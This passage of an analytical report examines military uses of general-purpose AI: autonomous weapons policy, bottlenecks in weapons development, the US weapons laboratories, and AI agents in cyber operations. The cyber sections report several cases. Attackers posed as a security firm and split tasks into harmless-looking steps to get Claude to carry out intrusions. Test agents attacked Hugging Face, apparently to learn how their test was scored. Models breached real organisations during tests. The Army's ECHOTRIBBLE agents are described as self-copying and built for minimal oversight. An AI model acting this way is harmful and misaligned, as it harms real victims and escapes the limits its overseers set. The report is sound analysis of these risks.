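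An FPV drone with terminal guidance normally counts as semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, so it does not need senior review. Drones that search for targets themselves are harder cases. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that Russia had begun using one, the V2U, which can find and choose targets with on-board AI. Suppliers may set stricter limits than the directive, as Anthropic did when it refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

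### The international debate

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a text. The current group of experts had a mandate to work out the elements of an agreement by 2026. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully and restricting the rest, for example by limiting where, for how long and against what they may operate. The UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have called for a binding treaty.

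Support for further talks is broad, but it does not include the states whose weapons matter most. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia among the three. In November 2025 a committee of the Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a similar resolution, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

Supporters of a treaty argue that software can't reliably tell whether a soldier is surrendering, and that it is unclear who is responsible for the death if it gets this wrong. They also fear that machines reacting to each other could escalate a conflict before people can stop it. Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that a guided drone may hit fewer bystanders than artillery. The opponents' case is convincing for a drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked, but much weaker for one that searches a town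 for people.

Verification may be the hardest obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which a state could change after the inspectors leave. The state would have a reason to change it, because a drone that needs approval is useless once jamming cuts its signal.

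## Can it speed up the development of weapons?

A new weapon goes through seven stages before it reaches the troops. Researchers look for a principle that might work, designers turn it into drawings and parts lists, and engineers simulate the design on a computer. A workshop then builds a prototype, a team tests it, officials decide whether it is safe and effective, and factories produce it. The stages overlap, and designers often have to revise their work after a failed test.

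The measured effects of general-purpose AI are mostly in software, mathematics and simulation, where a model's work can be checked quickly. A model can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again within seconds. In mathematics, programs called proof checkers verify each step of a formal proof. By contrast, a missile test can take months to prepare and usually destroys the missile.

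The table divides an invented ten-year missile programme into these stages. "Production" here means setting up the factory and building the first useful batch.

| Stage | Years | What a general-purpose model could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | Read the literature, propose ideas, run analyses | Good at the engineering, poor at open-ended questions |
| Design | 1 | Propose shapes and layouts | A few demonstrators |
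| Simulation | 1 | Write the code, run and compare many cases | Working systems, few independent measurements |
| Prototype | 2 | Prepare files for printers and machine tools | Hard to separate from the effect of 3D printing |
| Testing | 2 | Choose tests, analyse the data | Mostly plans |
| Approval | 1 | Draft safety documents | Mostly plans |
| Production | 2 | Schedule machines, find faults | Mostly plans |

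### The bottleneck calculation

Research, design and simulation take three of the ten years. If AI makes them ten times faster, they take 0.3 years. The other stages still take seven, so the programme takes 7.3 years and is only 10 ÷ 7.3 = 1.37 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the programme's time that AI affects (0.3), and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that part (10). Even if the first three stages took no time, the programme would take seven years, a speed-up of 1.43 times.

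AI could also save a lot of time by reducing the number of physical tests, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the four years of prototypes and testing consist of four one-year rounds of building a version, testing it and finding faults. If better simulation catches enough of these faults on the computer to remove two rounds, the programme takes 5.3 years. Avoiding those rounds would save almost as much time as the tenfold speed-up in design and analysis. But engineers can trust a simulation only to the extent that they have checked it against physical tests.

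The maximum possible speedup is much greater for software. In the earlier example, a four-week drone update consists of one week of programming and three of flight tests.

| What becomes ten times faster | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile: research, design and simulation | 10 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Missile: the same, with two fewer test rounds | 10 years | 5.3 years | 1.89 |
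| Drone software: programming only | 4 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 1.29 |
| Drone software: programming, plus two weeks of tests moved to a simulator | 4 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 3.1 |
| Drone software: every stage | 4 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 10 |

Software also needs almost no production, because a developer can copy a finished update to thousands of drones. This is partly why Transportation Command could build about 33 apps in two weeks. The last row is optimistic, though, because someone still has to fly the drone.

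### What happened in civilian software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of this speed reaches the user. It uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier.

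With all the tools combined, lines of code rose about 17-fold, and developers made 180% more commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the big app stores rose, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues blame the people further down the line, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between the AI's output and this human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, a simplified version of their model is:

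output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Ten times as much code with the same amount of review raises output by only 26%, and a million times as much code gives almost the same result. Doubling review capacity as well raises output to 2.5 times the original level. An armed force that buys coding models without adding testers would therefore waste most of the benefit.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and it covers mainly public code. A randomised trial it cites found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower. The 30% may also understate what the newest tools can do. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because these agents can't release software themselves.

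Military software is probably harder to get approved than a phone app, because an error can kill the crew. But users are easier to find. A drone unit that has lost its video link to jamming will install a fix the same day, whereas nobody may want another calendar app.

### Can agents do the research?

Writing code is only a small part of weapons research, which also requires choosing a promising question, deciding what evidence would settle it and noticing when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities by giving an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and web access. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded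 the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested its ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. It also spent less than half its budget. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

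Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. The results still suggest that, for now, it makes sense for a scientist to pick the question and for the agent to write the code and run the cases. Weapons research may be harder for the agent than AI research, because much of the literature is secret and many experiments need explosives or wind tunnels rather than a computer.

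### The US weapons laboratories

Three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain US nuclear weapons. They belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so the laboratories depend heavily on simulation. General-purpose AI should therefore suit their work well.

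In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three laboratories share. The announcement lists uses such as studying how plutonium ages, but reports no weapons results. The product chief of OpenAI, the model's supplier, predicted that "what once took years could happen in months".

Published research gives a better idea of what such a model does. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes agents that set up, run and analyse simulations of inertial fusion, in which a small fuel capsule is compressed until its atoms fuse. The agents also use the results to build an emulator, a faster program that approximates the full simulation. In a later version by Fernandez-Godino, Nissen and colleagues (2026), one agent prepares the geometry,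 another runs batches of simulations on a supercomputer and a third proposes new designs based on the results. This could remove much of the waiting between batches. The quality of the designs still depends on how accurately the simulation represents the physics.

The most tangible product so far is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle 11 feet tall that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), the laboratories designed, built and tested several versions in five months, work that normally takes about two years. AI helped design the vehicle's internal structure and decide where to put the sensors.

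Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that engineers connected the AI to their simulation software. If an engineer wanted to place the payload somewhere without letting it overheat, the AI ran the simulations, compared the results and offered several options. The article lists "OpenAI Version 3", probably o3, among the tools.

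NNSA (2026) claims that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. But cutting two years to five months is closer to five times faster. The five months ended in March and so exclude the balloon drop tests in May, more than seven months after work began. The accounts don't separate the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which produced the full-size structure in less than six days.

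The tests were also modest. The laboratories dropped two smaller versions from 32,000 feet, which can test stability and sensors but involves far less speed and heat than a warhead re-entering the atmosphere. Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to produce. The project is good evidence that AI and 3D printing together can shorten the time needed to build a simple prototype, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the laboratories could approve and build a weapon.

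### What the Genesis Mission has promised and produced

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI. The mission deserves only part of the credit, because work on the vehicle had begun in October.

Genesis targets the right bottlenecks. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls the handover from weapons designers to weapons producers "slow and inefficient" and describes backlogs at scarce test facilities. It proposes agents that schedule experiments to get more information from each test, and a shared digital model of design and production. Other models would draft safety analyses and cut the time for planning and documentation by more than half. In the missile example, halving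 the full year of approval would save six months, while a second tenfold speed-up of research, design and simulation could save only about three.

So far, these are only aims. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects after the first year, many with no direct connection to weapons. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award in July, $60 million over three years, went to a project to halve the development time of nuclear reactors. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that one of the October awards went to a plan to cut the time needed to design chips that withstand extreme cold and radiation from months to minutes. Such chips could be useful in weapons, but the project has only just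 received its money.

Code optimisation has produced a more concrete gain. Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and tests variations of existing code, to its Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, says in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that work that could take months or even years took "something like days". Experts still have to test the code before anyone uses it for science. Hernandez was describing scientific software in general, but faster code also lets a weapons laboratory run more simulations on the same machine.

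Shortages of money and usable data may slow the rest of the work. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, says in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that funding limits the mission's impact, that preparing old data for AI still takes a huge effort and that scientific instruments need upgrades. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices.

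The White House compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project. IFP, a Washington think tank, objects that the Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas Genesis had 26 challenges (the department has since raised the number to 33). IFP asks for measurable targets. For weapons, a useful target would be the time from a finished design to an approved first unit, since that stage takes most of the development time.

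### DARPA and China

DARPA has started several programmes that use general-purpose AI or might do so, but public results are still lacking:

- Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) is meant to produce an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) reports a three-year award to a team that includes the mathematician Terence Tao.
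- DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026) asks for research on how AI agents communicate.
- DARPA's *Automated Discovery for Design and Control of Turbulent Systems (AutoDIDACTS)* (2026) concerns turbulence, which affects the drag and heating of aircraft and missiles.
- DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) is the most relevant to the slow stages. Granted AI (2026), a company that advises applicants for grants, describes a digital copy of a vehicle, an AI agent that tests it and a flight test within three years.

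If CyPhER Forge works, it could reduce the number of test rounds, and in the missile example each round avoided saves a year. Mathematics is further from a usable weapon. A better theorem about turbulent flow might improve a simulation, which might improve a wing, but the wing would still have to be tested in a wind tunnel.

Chinese laboratories also use general-purpose models, but there is less public evidence of how they use them. In 2025 Wang Yongqing, a chief designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, told Chinese media that his team used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in its work on new warplanes. He said they spared researchers tedious screening work, but gave no measurements. That year the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek for autonomous driving. China Electronics Technology Group's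 experiment did include measurements, but it tested writing simulation reports, not designing weapons. None of this shows whether AI speeds up China's weapons development.

### Drone software in weeks, interceptors in years

The wars in Ukraine and Iran show the two extremes of how much bottlenecks slow weapons development. Ukrainian developers often say it takes weeks or a few months to counter a new kind of jamming with software. They can talk to the crews, try an update on a cheap drone and send the update to the front over the internet. If it fails, the unit loses a few drones and the developers learn from the failure.

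Interceptor missiles cost millions of dollars each and may have to hit targets travelling at several times the speed of sound. In January 2026, before the Iran war, Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise production of its newest Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 under a seven-year plan. A second agreement would raise production of interceptors for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights, from 96 a year to 400.

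At the old production rates, interceptors are slow to replace. According to press reports, US forces fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Replacing 150 would take about 19 months at 96 a year. The 2026 war then drew on the same stocks. If a war used 1,000 Patriot interceptors, the factory would need 20 months to replace them at 600 a year, assuming it sold none to other countries.

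The existing interceptors already work, so the manufacturer needs more machine tools, trained workers and parts, not a new design. If the assembly line can build 2,000 missiles a year but the supplier of their target-seeking sensors delivers only 700, the factory produces 700. A language model could search supplier records for such shortages, plan the use of machines and help a second supplier with its paperwork. This would help, but the second supplier would still have to build a production line and pass the tests.

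Software can also make a limited stock of weapons go further. Suppose an air-defence unit has 600 interceptors and fires two at every incoming missile, enough for 300 targets. If better tracking software allows it to fire only one at the easier half of the targets, it uses 1.5 per target on average and can engage 400, a third more, without a new factory. Once the software has passed its tests, an update could deliver this gain within weeks. The risk is that the software misjudges which targets are easy, and a missile that a second interceptor might have stopped hits a city.

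### Could huge numbers of AI researchers invent a weapon nobody foresees?

The calculation so far assumes a known type of weapon, but RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, has raised the possibility of an unknown one. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), RAND vice president Jim Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of people, "at the touch of a button". His testimony, drawn from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a still hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work.

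The first of their five problems is "wonder weapons". Mitre warned of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (Washington Times, 2025). The argument is that a developer can copy a trained model, so a country with enough computers could run a million copies, even though it couldn't train a million physicists in a year. The copies could work day and night, share every result and explore ideas that no human team has time for. If one of these ideas led to a decisive weapon, other countries would have no defence ready, because they wouldn't have known what to prepare for.

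The argument is most convincing for software, where the same computers can invent, test and copy the weapon, and much weaker for physical weapons. The Manhattan Project had many of the best physicists of its time, but it spent only about 4% of its money at Los Alamos, where they designed the bomb. More than four-fifths went to the industrial sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the nuclear material.

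Suppose a country has a million AI researchers and a test range that can run 200 experiments a year. If each researcher proposes one experiment, running them all would take 5,000 years. A defender of the RAND argument can reply that the researchers would select the best proposals first. If one idea in 1,000 works, testing ideas at random produces an average of one success every five years. If the researchers can pick ideas of which one in 20 works, the same range produces an average of ten successes a year. Matching that rate with random testing would require fifty times as much test capacity.

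So the disagreement depends on how well AI can judge an idea before anyone tests it. For a slightly better missile, it has decades of test data and good simulations. A weapon that nobody foresees may rely on effects for which there is little or no data, so simulations would be least reliable for the most surprising weapons. The agents in the Kirgis experiment were also poor at recognising dead ends, and a million copies of the same model may share the same weaknesses. Future models could improve on both points, and an unexpected combination of familiar technologies would need less new data. It is reasonable for a government to prepare for the possibility that Mitre warns about, particularly in software, but nobody currently has the evidence to forecast that it will happen.

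### What would automated factories change?

If AI could also run factories with few people, it could speed up weapons development far more than if it only helped with design, because production time would no longer be fixed. In the missile example, if prototypes and production became ten times faster, as well as research, design and simulation, seven years of work would shrink to 0.7. Testing and approval would still take three years, so the programme would take 3.7 years instead of ten, making it 2.7 times faster.

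Part of this is already possible for simple shapes. The Aires Tide engineers are considering whether to print vehicles at the test range, so they could change a design after a flight and test it again within days. A missile also needs electronics, a motor and explosives, which no single printer can produce. Solid rocket fuel has to harden after casting, and a model can't shorten that time much without changing the recipe, which would then need testing.

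Factories that could build the machines for more factories would matter even more. If such a system doubled its capacity every two years, one factory would become 32 in ten years. A country with a lead in automation could eventually outproduce a rival with better designs. But the new factories would need metals, electricity, chips and land, and today's factories would have to build the first generation of robots.

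Automation would also make mistakes more expensive. A slow factory might build 50 missiles before a test reveals a bad weld, while one ten times faster might build 500. The manufacturer would need either to check each missile on the line and speed up its tests, or to spend some of the saved time waiting for results.

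## What can it do in cyber operations?

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on an opponent or disrupt its systems. Nearly all the work is software, so the need for workshops and test ranges, which slows missile development, is much less of a constraint. An attacker must complete several phases, and AI agents have shown more ability in some than in others.

| Phase | What the attacker does | What agents have shown |
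|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds out what systems the target has and where they are weak | They do this quickly and for many targets at once |
| Entry | Gains a first foothold inside the network | They have done it in real incidents, but the main tests start inside |
| Movement | Gains more access rights and reaches other machines | The strongest evidence, from repeated tests |
| Effect | Copies secrets or disables something | They have copied and sorted data; there is little evidence on physical damage |
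| Concealment | Avoids discovery for as long as necessary | Few public tests measure it |

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides an attack into seven phases and claims that a leading model can complete all of them against a real network. Booz Allen is a US government contractor, and its report argues for faster investment in both offence and defence. The seventh phase is control of the target's network, which the attacker must then use to achieve a military result. For example, an army that controls a railway's office computers still has to stop the trains, or read the timetable for weeks without anyone noticing.

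### What the British tests measured

The best independent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for agents to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover and which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

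| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial equipment) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
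| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small gains in reliability make a big difference over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 96.3% success rate at each step would finish the whole chain in 30% of attempts. Raising the rate per step to 98.4% would double that to 60%. A model that looks mediocre can therefore look dangerous in its next version after only a modest gain in skill.

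AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or 5.9 times a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The margin is uncertain because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only about a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

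OpenAI went further in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), rating GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI may be cautious in rating its own model, but a high rating also advertises how powerful the model is.

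Some independent support came on 1 December, when AISI published results for its Zero Energy range. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way through, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The two Astra models developed and tested their own ideas for getting past the defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for the fastest run.

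Twelve successes out of twelve leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get that score about one time in twenty. The setting also helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, the target systems lacked the latest security updates, and nobody was on duty to respond to an intrusion. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let both models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. But AISI calls the results a floor, because a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve them.

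### How a defended military network differs

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. For military use, this is the most important gap in the evidence. Suppose an intruder takes 30 actions that could raise an alarm. If the defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one, the intruder has a 0.95³⁰, or 21%, chance of staying hidden. If they have a 1% chance, that rises to 74%. AISI's earlier ranges didn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms, so its success there is little help in judging which detection rate is more realistic.

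Military networks can also be cut off from the internet, and many contain equipment whose software has never been public. A model's training data includes a great deal about office computers but probably very little about an enemy's radar. The model could still experiment, as the Astra models did, but in a live network each failed experiment might alert someone.

However, an armed force also depends on railways, ports, fuel suppliers and telephone companies, which run ordinary company networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. In a war, agents would probably be useful against port operators well before they were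 useful against missile batteries.

Attackers may not need the newest closed models for long. On The Last Ones, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. One long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeded. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, and an armed force could remove their safeguards.

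### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the work into steps that looked harmless. Claude looked for weaknesses, gained access and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

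If the percentage measures labour, a team that does only 20% of the work itself can run five operations in the time it used to need for one, and at 10% it can run ten. But Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the percentage. Counting commands would exaggerate the AI's contribution, because a model can send thousands of trivial requests while a person makes the one important decision.

Anthropic published no technical traces that outside experts could use to check its account. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than legitimate users do. Critics also pointed out that the group relied on widely available hacking tools and had few successes. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The company had reasons both to publicise the danger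 and to show that it could catch the culprits. Its basic claim, that an agent did much of the routine work of a real intrusion, looks more believable after the AISI results than it did then, though the exact percentage remains unverified.

Later reports suggest use is growing. Booz Allen describes suspected Chinese attackers who reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. In Britain, victims reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. In its annual report, the NCSC forecasts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states (ITPro's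 *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

AI laboratories' agents have also broken into real systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. METR, a research non-profit, found that about 700 of 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* mentions a break-in to Australian government computers. These incidents are better evidence of capability than a simulation because the victims were real. They also show that it is hard to keep an agent to its assigned target.

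### ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's offensive agents

The US Army wants to use this kind of autonomy deliberately. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) uses documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to potential contractors to describe a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Its agents are meant to move through an enemy's network on their own, find targets and "neutralize" them, which can mean disabling a system temporarily or permanently. They are also meant to copy themselves to other devices, communicate as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards. Operators can set triggers beforehand that determine what the agents attack.

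ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage, and public evidence of a working tool is lacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found public slides showing a prototype planned for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. But the organisers only chose a bid from the 65 proposals on 8 October, and the contract still had to follow. Six months from that choice would be April 2027.

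It is also unclear how much a frontier model could contribute. The Army wants light software that works on networks without an internet connection. As with drones, a frontier model is too big to run on them, and contacting one in a data centre would create the kind of traffic the agents are supposed to avoid. A frontier model may be more useful for writing and testing the software beforehand, while a smaller program makes the decisions inside the enemy's network.

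Hyrum Anderson, who heads an AI security company, worries that if an enemy directed its operations through a hacked American water utility, an agent following the trail could shut the utility down too (Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*). A human operator might recognise the water company and stop to ask before acting, but an agent under orders to stay silent can't.

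The Army's public statements about its current agents sound much more cautious than the ECHOTRIBBLE project page, which requires a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that all work is "safeguarded with a human in the loop". Both statements can be accurate if Eubank means today's agents and the page describes a future one. But a person can't approve each step an agent takes on a disconnected network, so the Army will have to give up either some oversight or some missions.

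### What are cyber operations worth in a war?

Breaking into a network is useful to an armed force only if it changes something. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared 1,841 cyber attacks with more than 26,000 acts of violence by both sides in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, testing whether a rise in one predicted a change in the other. They found that cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides even had trouble reacting to events at the front. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

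The study could only count attacks that became known, and many of those were simple attempts to block websites. It also wasn't designed to measure espionage. If a stolen map helps artillery hit a depot, the hit appears in the data as violence, but the theft may not appear. The finding is therefore strong evidence that frequent disruption doesn't force an enemy to fight differently, but only weak evidence about the effects of espionage.

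*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) explains why disruptive cyber operations often achieve less than expected. An attacker works inside someone else's systems and has to stay hidden while learning how they behave. This creates a trade-off between speed, intensity (how much damage the attack does) and control (whether it does what the attacker intended and nothing else). Improving one tends to worsen the others. A fast attack leaves less time to study the target, so its effects are weaker or less predictable. A powerful attack needs deeper access, which takes longer and gives the defenders more chances to notice.

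His five cases all come from Russia's conflict with Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. In 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers after many months of preparation, but the electricity companies restored it within hours by operating switches manually. A more ambitious attack on the grid in 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, did far more damage because it spread quickly by itself, but it also got out of control and hit companies around the world, including some in Russia.

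The attack on the satellite company Viasat is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of the company's modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The attack was well timed and did lasting damage, and Viasat had to ship many replacement modems. The hackers Kostyuk and Zhukov studied had struggled to react to events, but the Viasat attackers knew when the invasion would start because their own side had chosen the time.

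The Viasat attack still fits Maschmeyer's argument in one respect, because it also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, an effect that had no military value for Russia. Its effect on the fighting is disputed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later said that the army used satellite links mainly as a backup to landlines. The attack was well timed and succeeded, but it didn't give Russia a quick victory, though the invasion's failure around Kyiv doesn't prove that the attack was useless.

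### Which of these limits could agents remove?

Agents most clearly ease the shortage of skilled labour. A hypothetical operation against a railway's signalling might need 50 days to find a way in, 30 to move through the network, 100 to study the signals and prepare the effect, and 20 to test it. If agents make the first two parts ten times faster, the total falls from 200 days to 128. If they also make the third part ten times faster, it falls to 38, which is short enough to include the attack in an offensive planned two months ahead. AISI's ranges provide evidence that agents can speed up the first two parts, but hardly any for the third.

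An army can also make up for unreliable access by breaking into more networks. If access to one enemy network has a 20% chance of surviving until the day the army needs it, five such networks give a 67% chance that at least one still works, and twenty give 99%. Few armies have enough specialists to maintain access to that many networks, but AI agents could. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If the same model broke into all twenty networks through the same weakness, one security update could end access to them all.

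Better understanding of the target should also improve control, so agents could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off and give an attacker more speed without losing precision. They don't remove the trade-off, because more activity still creates more chances of discovery, and an attacker without an exact copy of the enemy's system can't test the final effect properly. Agents that copy themselves and pick their own route also risk spreading beyond the attacker's control, as NotPetya did. Unlike NotPetya, which followed fixed instructions, an agent may find a way around a limit that its makers thought was secure.

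The enemy's ability to recover doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. A power company that can operate its switches by hand needs the same few hours to restore power after a brilliant attack as after a clumsy one, unless the attack destroys equipment. More generally, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their basic goals.

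Language models may help espionage more than disruption, because they can also read what the attacker steals. If 100 analysts spent two minutes checking each of a million stolen documents, the work would take about 42 eight-hour days. Models could sort the documents in hours and leave the analysts a few thousand to check. A military staff that lacks good intelligence would value that more than a brief power cut. However, public evidence from a war is lacking, and successful spies have good reason to keep such evidence secret.

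### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders have some natural advantages in using AI. They have the plans of their own network, can run agents on it every day and don't have to hide. They can also find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. AISI writes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws by using recent models.

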